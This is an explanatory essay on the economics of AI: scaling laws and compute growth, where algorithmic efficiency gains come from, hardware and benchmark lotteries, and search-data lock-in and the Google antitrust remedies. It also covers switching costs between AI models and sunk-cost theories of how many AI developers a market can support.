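Since 2020, AI developers have had a rule for predicting how much a model will improve if they train it with more computation, much as computer buyers used Grosch's law to predict how much more powerful a bigger computer would be. This makes AI a good test of whether technologies that use more resources win.

### The arithmetic of a scaling law

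A language model trains by predicting the next piece of a text, and its average error falls in a regular way as training compute rises. A common formula for this relationship is

L = E + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the error and C is the training compute. E is the irreducible error, which no model can remove because writing is partly unpredictable. The rest, A × C^(−α), is the reducible error. Researchers estimate E, A and α by training models of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results.

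If α is 0.05, ten times the computation multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11 per cent. The next tenfold increase removes 11 per cent of what is left. Halving the reducible error takes 2^20, or about a million, times the computation. A bigger training run should therefore keep outperforming a smaller one of the same design, but each further improvement takes far more computation than the last.

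The exponent varies with the training text and with how developers split it into pieces. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates for transformers from 0.092 to 0.154. At 0.154, ten times the computation removes 30 per cent of the reducible error.

A modest fall in error can accompany a large gain in ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale, using the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained with ten times the compute score about 15 points higher on this index. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and its later Claude Opus 4.8 are 16 points apart. The estimate comes from comparing models that also differ in other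 ways, so compute may not account for all 15 points.

### What changed after the early scaling laws

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a scaling law that led them to recommend using most of any extra computation to train larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this in 2022 by showing that many large models had trained on too little text for their size, as Dwyer (2026) recounts in *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws*.

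The size of the mistake can be calculated from formulas that Gundlach and colleagues reproduce. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of one). For a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which they treat as typical of notable models in 2023, the two recipes give the following results.

| | 2020 recipe | 2022 recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 50 billion | 5.8 billion |
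| Tokens of training text | 43 billion | 373 billion |
| Reducible error | 0.53 | 0.43 |

A developer following the 2022 recipe could match the 2020 result with 3.7 times less computation. With equal training computation, the 2022 recipe produces a better model that takes roughly an eighth as much computation to run, because it is smaller and each parameter in use takes about two operations per token.

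Both laws cover only the first stage of training. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes its successful approaches more likely. Cunningham and colleagues report that scaling laws for this stage remain "largely unpublished", which makes it hard for outsiders to check how much the extra computation improves a model's performance.

Developers also give models more computation while they answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in first-stage training compute would have, though it made the models substantially more expensive to run. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without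 reasoning.

### The growth of training and serving

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. The cost of training has risen more slowly, 3.5-fold a year, largely because the performance of AI chips per dollar has lately improved by about 49 per cent a year.

Developers have also trained their models for longer. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. Leading developers may reach that limit around 2027, after which growth in training computation would have to come from more or better chips.

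The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the computation used in training runs. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Training runs can keep growing faster than the chip supply only if leading developers take a larger share of the world's chips or use more of their own chips for training. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI, while the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025.

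Developers published little about their training runs after 2024, so the data behind these growth rates are sparse for that period. The rates also leave out most of the computation used to develop a model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest into experiments.

Use of the finished models is growing faster still. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports that the number of tokens processed was growing about tenfold a year, both at Google and across all providers, but estimates that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows only 3.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's newer *Data Insights* for November 2026 estimates that capacity for AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Tokens are an imperfect measure of computation because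 small models use less computation per token, and nobody outside the companies knows the average size of the models in use.

### Whether the smallest useful model is growing too

Growth among the largest models doesn't show that a trend is driven, so the minimum test checks whether the smallest useful model has also grown. The answer depends on what counts as useful.

If winning means reaching a fixed level of ability, the minimum computation needed is falling steeply. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computation needed to match the error of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less.

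If "useful" means good enough to compete for users with this year's rivals, the standard rises every year. A model that fits on the same graphics card as its predecessor may then take more computation to train, because the developer can train it on much more text. The 2022 recipe already produces models that are small relative to the computation used to train them. Applying the minimum test in this second sense would require a yearly record of how much computation was used to train the smallest models that people still choose.

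Epoch AI's fivefold growth rate can't provide that record because it describes only the top five models. Gundlach and colleagues use a rate of 4.1-fold a year for a wider group of notable models, which suggests that growth isn't confined to the top five. But models often count as notable because they are unusually capable, so this group probably leaves out many small ones.

Among frontier models, the trend towards more training compute is driven, since developers deliberately pay for larger runs, but the compute used to reach a fixed level of ability is falling. It is still unclear whether ordinary commercial models have a general bias towards more training compute. The best way to find out would be to compare mid-sized models with their direct successors.

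### Why better methods help large developers more

Better methods might let small developers catch up. An earlier study estimated that such methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, which would let a developer in 2023 match a 2012 result with 1/22,000 of the computation. Gundlach and colleagues investigated where these gains came from and whether developers of every size could have had them.

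In one study, researchers started with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one part at a time with an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same error.

| Part of the model or its training | Change tested | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model rescales its internal numbers | After each step to before it | 1.87× |
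| Rule for adjusting parameters | SGD to AdamW | 1.67× |
| Way of marking word order | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44× |
| Calculation at each artificial neuron | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| How the size of adjustments changes during training | Three schedules compared | Under 1.05× |

The modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as a "retro" version that the team made by reverting four parts together. If the separate gains multiplied, as people often assume, it would have been 3.55 times as efficient. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because the rest of the car doesn't suit the engine.

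They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, a design common before transformers that reads text one token at a time. At the smallest scale, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient. Even with generous estimates from other studies for better data and other improvements, they could explain only about a 76-fold gain, far short of 22,000-fold.

Their proposed explanation is that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. They trained transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million, and fitted a scaling law to each design. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. Because the LSTM's error falls more slowly as computation increases, the LSTM needs increasingly more computation than the transformer to reach the same error. With these exponents, each tenfold increase in the transformer's training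 compute multiplies its advantage by 10^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9 times to 29 times as the target error was lowered.

Extending the curves to the typical budget of 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360 times. The move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the change from the 2020 recipe to the 2022 one for a factor of 3.7, and the remaining methods for a factor of about 2.6. This leaves part of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained, and the team suggests that better data or methods they didn't test might account for it.

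At a budget of 10^16 operations, the total gain from better methods may be only about 20-fold. Under Moore's law, computer chips improve about 32-fold in ten years, so a small developer would have gained less from better methods than from better hardware. Gundlach and colleagues therefore conclude that larger developers gain more, and this holds even if every method is public. They add that a small laboratory may fail to recognise a method that works well only at large scale.

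The differences between the exponents are well measured for small models, but the figure of 3,360 is very uncertain because it depends on extending the curves to at least tens of thousands of times more computation than the largest test models used. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter can lower the total to 485 or raise it to 35,860, even if the curves still match the experiments at 10^16 operations. The 2020 scaling law went wrong partly because it was also based on small models. The LSTM might do better with more careful tuning at larger sizes, and the study only covers methods up to 2023, before most of the work on reinforcement learning and reasoning.

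### What this means for AI that improves AI

Cunningham and colleagues use the result to ask whether AI systems could speed up AI research without any growth in computing power or human labour. They usually assume that ability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is the training compute, so better methods can fully replace extra computation.

An extreme alternative is min(A, T) × T, in which methods help only if there is enough computation to use them. Suppose A and T are both 10, so that ability is 100 under either formula. If AI researchers raise A to 40, ability rises to 400 under the first formula but stays at 100 under the second until somebody provides more computation. If T also rises to 40, ability reaches 1,600 under both.

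The yearly gains from better methods attributed to Gundlach and colleagues are 1.5 times for small training runs and 2.5 times for the largest, which compound over ten years to factors of about 58 and 9,500. Their revised text gives about 2.1 times a year along the path of typical notable models. If large training runs are necessary to benefit from better methods, an AI system that can improve only the methods will eventually stall.

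But Cunningham and colleagues also offer another reading, in which large training runs have an advantage partly because researchers have been designing methods for them. If computing power had stopped growing, researchers would have had more reason to look for methods that get the most out of small runs, as some academic laboratories already do.

### Lotteries in hardware, software and tests

A method can also win because it suits the tools that happen to be available. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for this effect. Its main example is neural networks, the family of methods that includes today's language models. Most of the ideas behind neural networks were decades old before the networks became popular. Training them requires many multiplications that a computer can do at the same time, but ordinary processors mostly carried out instructions in sequence.

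Graphics processors, developed for video games and film graphics, could do many simple calculations at once, and researchers began using them for neural networks in the 2000s. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to teach a system to recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors. Chip makers have since designed chips specifically for neural networks, so an approach that happened to suit existing hardware now influences how new hardware is designed.

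Designs that need different operations can be at a disadvantage as a result. Capsule networks, an attempt to help image recognition cope with rotated objects, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on graphics processors and other AI chips. Developing a new chip for such a design was also risky. Hooker estimated that it would cost $30–80 million over two to three years.

Hardware can also hold back methods that save computation. In 2020, several good ways of compressing models didn't work well with existing chips, though Hooker expected chip makers to fix this. They have largely done so for one form of compression, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. Epoch AI assumes chips that calculate with four-bit numbers when it estimates serving capacity. Hardware therefore doesn't always favour methods that use more computation, but a method that uses less may have to wait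 until it is popular enough for chip makers to support it.

Programming languages had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s, AI students learned LISP and Prolog, which suited systems built from logical rules. Neural networks were awkward to write in either language, and good software for them appeared only in the 2000s.

The choice of tests can also affect which model wins. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) ranked over 55 language models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight tasks. Across the 70 possible ways to choose four of those tasks, six different models came first. They also point out that averaging scores over many tasks favours all-round models over specialists. That probably helps large general-purpose models against small ones that do a single job well.

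The Epoch index reduces this problem by combining many more tests, but it still gives each model a single number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding test, and worse on a test involving images, than expected from their overall scores. A customer who needs only one of these skills could reasonably choose a model with a lower overall score.

### Whether AI research has narrowed

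If researchers mostly follow the winning method, its rivals may never become good enough to challenge it. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022) looked for signs of this by sorting AI papers from a public archive by topic. They found that the variety of topics had stagnated in recent years. Research involving companies was less varied than academic research but more influential, and company researchers tended to specialise in methods that need a lot of data and computation.

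Nobody may have a strong reason to preserve a variety of methods, because a researcher who keeps working on a neglected one bears the burden, while everyone benefits if the popular method later reaches a limit. Companies also have reason to concentrate on methods they can use in many products.

The study shows stagnation more clearly than narrowing, and it doesn't show that companies chose badly. They may have concentrated on these methods because the methods worked. The study came out before ChatGPT, so it doesn't cover how the boom in language models affected the variety of research.

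Dwyer's review describes a more recent shift in research from making models as large as possible to making better use of limited computation. His sources cover careful selection of training text, compression, and models that use only some of their parameters for each token. The review doesn't measure what share of research this work represents. Much of the work aims to make transformers need less computation, so research can focus more on efficiency without exploring many alternatives to the winning design.

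### The falling price of a fixed ability

The best evidence against a general advantage for systems that use more computation is how quickly a given ability gets cheaper. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Cheaper chips and lower profit margins can account for part of that fall. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of the gain in efficiency alone, which range from 3.5-fold to 10-fold a year when they include all stages of training.

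Many customers do not need the best model. Someone who wants to sort invoices gains nothing from a system that can also do advanced physics. Once a small model sorts them accurately enough, a larger one just costs more, so competition for this kind of work favours models that use less computation.

A developer on a fixed training budget would still fall behind the leaders. Suppose the leaders use five times as much computation each year and everyone's methods become three times as efficient. The leaders' effective computation, meaning computation multiplied by efficiency, then grows 15-fold a year. The developer with the fixed budget gains only threefold a year and needs about two and a half years to match one year of the leaders' progress. If methods improve only 1.5-fold a year at small scale while the leaders still gain 15-fold, the developer needs nearly seven years.

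Yet models that run on a consumer graphics card have trailed the leading models by a year or less. They probably keep up because their developers can still spend heavily on training, even though the finished models need little computation to run. These models are therefore good evidence about the cost of using AI, but weaker evidence about the cost of developing it.

A shortage of chips would strengthen the case for small models. If use is a fifth of capacity today, and use grows tenfold a year while capacity grows 3.4-fold, use would reach capacity in about 18 months. Epoch AI expects such a shortage to raise the price of the most capable models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. This fits Lotka's argument that the advantage passes to variants that use less once the spare supply is gone.

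### Merit or accumulated investment

Among models of the same design, those trained with more computation win on merit because they make fewer errors. Whether customers want the more accurate model depends on the job and the price.

The transformer's victory over other designs is harder to explain by merit alone. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM by counting operations, so its advantage in their tests doesn't depend on how fast graphics processors run it. That is good evidence that the design has real merit, at least at small scale. But transformers have also had years of tuning that older designs never got, and tuning can change how methods compare. A 2025 study chose better settings and nearly closed the gap between SGD and Adam, two rules for adjusting parameters, in training transformers. Researchers had long thought SGD was inherently worse for this.

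Both causes contribute, and they reinforce each other. Real gains from computation attracted money and researchers, whose work then made the favoured design better at using still more computation. Nobody knows how much of the transformer's lead comes from this investment. Finding out would require tuning a rival design at many sizes, up to that of the leading models. Gundlach and colleagues consider such tuning infeasible for much larger models, and the companies that could come closest to affording it have already invested heavily in transformers.

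## How data and integration keep users with a system

A rival with enough money can buy chips and copy published methods, but it usually can't buy the record of what another company's customers asked for and clicked on. An established product may also connect to so many other programs that replacing it would disrupt a whole office. Either advantage could keep users with a system after a better or cheaper one appears.

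### The data loop

People who use a search engine leave data behind, such as which results they click. The company uses these data to improve its results, which attracts more people, who leave more data. This is a form of learning by using in which the company can keep what it learns to itself.

The loop works only if extra data still improves quality, which stops once a company has enough examples. Rivals must also have no other way to get equivalent data, such as paying people to produce it.

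Even then, the strength of the loop depends on how much users respond to better quality. Suppose a company gains 100 users by luck, and their data improve the product enough to attract another 50. Those 50 attract 25 more, and so on, until the total approaches 200. If the first 100 attract only one more user, the total stops at about 101 and the loop has little effect.

### Why people stay with Google

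Google handles about 90 per cent of the world's web searches. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on why Google's share is so large. In spring 2024 the researchers recruited Americans who searched with Google or Bing on a desktop or laptop computer. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used, and 1,461 kept it for the full two months.

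The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to several groups. Market shares stayed the same in a control group, but not in the others.

| Group | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice | Asked people to pick a default search engine and helped them set it | 1.2% chose Bing |
| Switch bonus | Offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked people to choose | 58% switched, and 33% of those kept Bing |
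| Default change | Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, with no reminder afterwards | 81% accepted, and Bing's share among them was 46% after two months |

People in the active-choice group could change search engines with almost no effort, but hardly anyone did, so the effort of switching doesn't explain why most people stay with Google. The estimated switching cost in the study's statistical model is less than half a cent per two weeks.

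Many people had underestimated Bing. Of those in the switch-bonus group who chose to keep it, 66 per cent said it was better than they had expected. Inattention also matters. Of those in the default-change group who were still using Bing, 42 per cent said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort, and 38 per cent said they preferred it. About a third of users never reconsider their default, according to estimates from the model. Google's payments for default placement therefore help it partly by keeping people from trying a rival.

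Most people do prefer Google, though, and about a quarter of its users stayed with it even when offered $25 to use Bing for two weeks. But $1 was enough to raise Bing's share to 31 per cent, so many Google users are not locked in. Allcott and colleagues estimate that if everyone paid attention, knew how good both search engines were and could switch freely, Bing's share of American desktop searches would rise from 11 to 24 per cent, and Google would keep the rest.

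### What more search data are worth

To measure the value of data, the researchers used Bing's records for 43,991 search terms that were new to its logs. They tracked how often people clicked the top result as searches for each term accumulated. Because clicks can also change for unrelated reasons, such as a news story going stale, they counted only changes that came from Bing putting a different result at the top.

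More data improved the search results, but each doubling of the number of searches added only about half a percentage point to the click rate. Going from 5,000 searches to 10,000 therefore helps about as much as going from one to two. With Google's data, Bing's average click rate would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent.

Both conditions for the loop seem to hold in web search, since extra data still help and Google's rivals can't easily get the same data. The weakest part of the loop is how users respond to quality. For some participants, the browser extension reversed the order of Bing's results on every page. They rated Bing lower, but its market share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which could be chance, though a fall of up to 9 points would also fit the data. In the researchers' model, the whole loop made other changes in market share only about 1 per cent larger, and giving Bing all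 of Google's data left Google's share at 88.9 per cent.

Allcott and colleagues call their analysis of search data speculative. It relies on strong assumptions, covers only new search terms, and concerns a rival, Bing, that already has a great deal of data. Their fitted formula implies that a search engine with a tenth of Bing's data would have a click rate of about 21.7 per cent. Access to Google's data would raise that rate by about three percentage points, compared with 1.3 for Bing. People who don't mind slightly worse results may still refuse much worse ones, so a lack of data could keep newcomers out even if it does little to hold back Microsoft.

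### The order to share Google's data

A US court is now trying data sharing in practice. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, and in September 2025 he decided on the remedies. According to Fortune (2025), he expected access to information about Google's index of web pages to help small search engines such as DuckDuckGo and AI services such as ChatGPT "narrow the scale gap" and therefore the gap in quality. The simulation by Allcott and colleagues doesn't directly contradict him, because it covers Bing and only uses data on searches and clicks.

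The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains the final terms, which require Google to disclose information about its index, share some user data, and supply search results and search advertisements to qualified competitors. Judge Mehta included makers of AI chatbots because chatbots answer many of the same questions as search engines, and he wanted to stop Google from extending its dominance into AI. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, show users a choice of search engines, or stop all payments for distribution.

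The experiment suggests that little was lost by not requiring a choice screen. Allcott and colleagues estimate that showing one to Chrome users would reduce Google's share by only 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default for two weeks and then asking people to choose would reduce it by 15 points, with almost no harm to users, because they would have tried Bing first. The court's order includes no such measure. It does ban exclusive distribution contracts for six years (MediaPost, *Judge Won't Immediately Pause Google Antitrust Order*), which could lead some browser and phone makers to offer people other search engines.

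Data sharing has been slow to start. Competitors must first meet security standards, accept audits and show that they plan to compete. In May 2026 the US Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) put the earliest likely access at "late fall 2026 or early winter 2027". Google asked the court to suspend the data sharing while it appealed. According to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026), Mehta refused because any harm was still months away, but he required 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access so that Google can ask again.

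MLex's *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling* (2026) reports that the government has also appealed and wants the trial court to consider harsher remedies. Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The appeals court had not set a date when the government filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) on 21 October.

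The European Union has a similar rule. A decision of 16 July 2026, described in the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, sets out how Google must share anonymised search data with other search engines and with chatbots that offer search. PPC Land reports that Google's own method of protecting privacy removed almost every rare search from the data, and small competitors have the least data of their own on these searches. Nearly 39 per cent of searches on Bing are for terms that people enter fewer than 100 times a year. The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reports that Google has asked an EU court to suspend the order.

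### User data in AI models

Less is known about the data loop in AI models. Developers differ in what they collect and from whom. In 2025, for example, OpenAI could train on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they opted out, but by default it did not train on business customers' data. Conversations are also harder to learn from than clicks, because a user who accepts an answer may not know it is wrong.

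Coding tools get a clearer signal, since programmers either accept a suggestion or ignore it. Cursor, which makes one of these tools, reported in September 2025 that a model trained on such responses made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), but programmers saw fewer suggestions they didn't want. This improved the tool, but it doesn't show how far a competitor without the data would fall behind.

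Open-weight models give some reason to doubt that private user data are decisive. Their developers don't see how people use downloaded copies, though many also run their own services. Yet these models are only a few months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's index. Developers can also pay specialists to write examples, or train on the output of other models, so rivals may be able to get equivalent data more easily in AI than in search.

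### How integration makes switching costly

An AI system can connect to cloud services, an operating system, office software and its users' files. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes how one company can own several of these layers. The same company can rent out the computers, develop the model, build it into office software and collect data on how people use it.

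Switching to another model gets harder the longer a business uses one. The business writes instructions that suit the model, connects it to company databases, and checks that it handles confidential files safely. Staff learn which tasks it does badly. Each step makes the system more useful, but the business would have to repeat much of the work for another model.

Rapid progress can discourage businesses from switching systems, even though it keeps producing better alternatives. Suppose moving to a rival takes $120,000 of staff time and saves $5,000 a month, so a business needs two years to recover the cost. If it expects to choose again in a year because models improve so quickly, it would recover only half and should stay with its current system.

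These costs are very different from the half a cent in the search experiment. Someone who changes search engines can type the same words into a different box, whereas a company that changes its AI model may have to test hundreds of tasks again. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how likely businesses are to stay with an AI model. It may be a better guide to casual chatbot users, who have less to rebuild.

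### A business that adapts to one model

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine how a business's experience with one developer's AI models affects competition. In the first period, an established developer sets its fee and decides how much information and how many tools to publish. A business then adapts the developer's AI model for its own application. As people use the application, the business learns to adapt that family of models more cheaply. In the second period, a new developer offers a competing model, and the business decides whether to switch.

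The quality of the underlying AI models stays fixed, so the old model's advantage comes from the business's own experience with it. Suppose two models are equally good and cost the same to use, and adapting the application to either would normally cost $100,000. Experience with the old model reduces that to $60,000, while published tools reduce the cost for the new one to $80,000. The business stays with the old model, although a new user would have no reason to prefer it. The business would switch if more than half of the $40,000 saving from experience carried over to the new model.

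Published tools for adapting the established model can also help a business adapt a competitor's. The established developer's best strategy therefore depends on how much the business learns from experience.

| Learning from experience | Fee | Openness | What the business does later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | High | Full | Switches |
| Stronger | High | Restricted | Stays |
| Strongest | Low | Partial, but greater than before | Stays |

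When a business learns little from experience with a system, keeping it as a customer would cost the developer too much, so the developer earns what it can before the business leaves. If the business learns a great deal, the developer benefits from charging a low fee, because this encourages the business to build up experience. The developer can then publish more and still keep its customer, so openness is not a reliable sign that customers can leave easily.

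Forcing the developer to be fully open can backfire. If openness makes the competitor too attractive, the developer has no reason to charge a low fee in the hope of keeping the business. It raises the fee, and the business may adapt the model less. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap" when the early loss is larger than the later gain from easier switching. The trap can disappear if the business can take its experience with it when it switches.

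The paper also considers a merger between the developer and the business. The merged firm no longer charges itself a fee, so it invests more in adapting the model, but it also gives up the chance to use a better-suited competitor. Customers gain from the merger if learning is strong enough and can lose if it is weak. Tight integration can therefore benefit users even when it shuts out rivals.

All of this is theoretical and assumes only two developers and one business. The most important number is how much experience carries over between AI models, which can't be derived from the theory.

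### Less pressure to fix faults

Customers who can't easily leave may also get a worse product. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a supplier that decides how much to spend on preventing harm and a customer that decides how closely to check the system. Checking is worthwhile only if the customer can act on what it finds, for example by demanding compensation or threatening to leave. High switching costs weaken the threat to leave, so the customer checks less. The supplier is then less likely to be penalized for faults, so it fixes fewer of them.

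The model divides the customer's power to act on evidence by 1 + s, where s is the switching cost. When s is 9, the customer has a tenth of the power it would have if switching were free. In the worked example, the chance of harm is 60 per cent if the supplier does nothing about it. The table adds results from the same equations for the two extremes, free switching and no possibility of leaving.

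| Switching cost | Independent audits | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving is impossible | No | 42% |
| 9 | No | 37% |
| 1 | No | 27% |
| 0 | No | 21% |
| 1 | Yes | 0% |

Easier switching reduces the chance of harm, but even free switching leaves a considerable chance because the supplier still controls much of the evidence. Independent audits reduce it more in this example. The percentages come from made-up inputs, so they illustrate the mechanism and don't estimate real risks. The reasoning seems sound where a customer is the main check on a supplier, but less sound where the supplier worries about its reputation with new customers.

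### What makes switching easier

Shared connection standards remove some of the repeated work. Connecting five AI systems to 20 databases and other tools takes 5 × 20 = 100 separate connectors without a standard, but only 5 + 20 = 25 with one, because each system and each tool needs only its own. Anthropic published such a standard, the Model Context Protocol, in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google later adopted it. A business that changes models can then keep its connections, though it still has to rewrite instructions and repeat its tests. As with Katz and Shapiro's compatible telephones, everyone can use the same design without one company owning the market.

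Routing services send requests to many models through a single connection. OpenRouter, for example, lets customers switch among models from many developers without changing suppliers. Businesses can also set this up themselves. Xu and colleagues note that Cursor combines models from several developers in one product. Switching works best for tasks that different models do about equally well. An application built around one model's behavior will probably need retesting with another. AI coding tools may also reduce this work, since much of it is rewriting and testing software.

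Governments can lower the cost of moving between clouds. The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to help customers move to a competitor, and as adopted it bans switching charges from 12 January 2027. This makes moving files cheaper, but customers still have to rewrite any program that relies on one provider's special features.

Switching between AI models also may not change who runs the computers. Marciniak points out that several competing models can depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. A business could therefore change models often and still pay the same data centre.

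## Whether a winning method leaves few owners

Inventing the winning design doesn't bring control of the market if others can copy it. Researchers at Google developed the transformer. But at the end of 2023, Google received only 7 per cent of spending on generative AI, while OpenAI's ChatGPT, built on the same design, received 39 per cent, according to market data in *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024).

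Patents and trade secrets can keep others from using a design, but in AI the main obstacle is probably money, because a developer has to pay for a training run before it can sell anything.

### How the cost of entry limits the number of firms

A cost is sunk if a firm cannot recover it by leaving the market. John Sutton based a theory of market structure on such costs in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), and *The Biotechnology Sector* (Sheldon 2008) sets out the arithmetic.

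Suppose customers spend a total of S on a product, and N identical firms each decide how much to produce, taking the others' output as given. Each firm's sales are S/N. More firms push the price closer to the cost of production, and each firm keeps a fraction 1/N of its sales after paying that cost. Each firm therefore earns S/N × 1/N = S/N². If entry costs F, firms keep entering until S/N² falls to F, which gives N = √(S/F).

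| Market size S | Cost of entry F | Number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 25 | 2 |
| 400 | 25 | 4 |
| 400 | 100 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 2 |

A market of 100 supports ten firms when entry costs 1, because each earns 100/10² = 1, just enough to cover that cost. It supports only two when entry costs 25. If the entry cost stays at 25 while the market grows to 400, the market supports four. But if the cost grows in proportion to the market, the number of firms stays at two however large the market becomes.

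Fiercer price competition leaves room for fewer firms. If rivals undercut each other until prices only cover the cost of production, a second firm can never recover its cost of entry, so the market supports just one. A price war is therefore poor evidence that a market will stay competitive. Korinek and Vipra thought AI was close to this situation in 2024, when many observers noted that the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models.

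### When firms choose how much to spend

In some industries, technology sets the cost of entry, such as the cost of building the smallest factory that can produce efficiently. Sutton calls these sunk costs exogenous. He calls sunk costs endogenous when firms choose how much to spend, usually on research or advertising to make customers willing to pay more. A growing market increases the reward for having the best product, so firms spend more.

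How many firms survive depends on how quickly the returns to this spending diminish. Suppose that doubling a product's quality multiplies the research cost by about 2 to the power γ. In a very large market, the number of firms settles where

N + 1/N − 2 = γ/2

If γ is 2, doubling quality costs four times as much and N is about 2.6. If γ is 6, it costs 64 times as much and N is about 4.8. Steeply diminishing returns allow more firms, but the number still stops rising.

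Customers may still be better off. In the case Ford and Stern (2011) worked through in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, with γ equal to 2, the number of firms slowly fell and the price rose once firms began to spend on quality. But quality rose much faster than the price, so customers got more for each dollar.

In a later version of the theory, heavy spending concentrates a market only if it wins customers from other product lines. An industry whose products are poor substitutes for one another can spend a lot on research and still have many firms. The theory, which economists call the "bounds approach", gives only a minimum level of concentration. *Market Structure* (Sutton, 2007) reviews fifteen years of work that uses this approach to explain why some industries are more concentrated than others.

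Genetically modified crops may be an example. From 1996 to 2000, American biotechnology companies spent the equivalent of 71 per cent of their sales revenue on research, compared with about 11 per cent for drug makers. After a wave of mergers, six companies accounted for over 80 per cent of the field trials of these crops in the United States. Sheldon finds Sutton's theory a plausible explanation, though he did not test it statistically. Rising research costs were not the only reason for the mergers, since the large companies bought start-ups partly to avoid licensing genes, seed lines and laboratory methods from separate owners.

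### Whether AI's costs are outgrowing its market

Korinek and Vipra describe AI models as a textbook case of high fixed costs and low running costs. The computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost an estimated $130 million. The same model can edit prose, check code and plan holidays. In Sutton's terms, money spent on a better general-purpose model can win customers in many lines of business, which gives companies more reason to outspend their rivals.

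They argue that rising costs reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size can support. But the market is growing too, and they could not tell whether costs or the market would grow faster. Under Sutton's formula, if costs triple every year while the market doubles, the number of firms falls by about 18 per cent a year, so ten firms become fewer than four within five years. If the market also triples every year, all ten can stay.

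Some developers dropped out. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think rising costs played an important part in all three. But xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, had a model among the world's top three within 17 months, so a newcomer with enough money could still catch up.

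The sums have since become much larger. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026) puts planned capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) reports a Bloomberg count of more than $3 trillion in future spending commitments by these four companies and Oracle. That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

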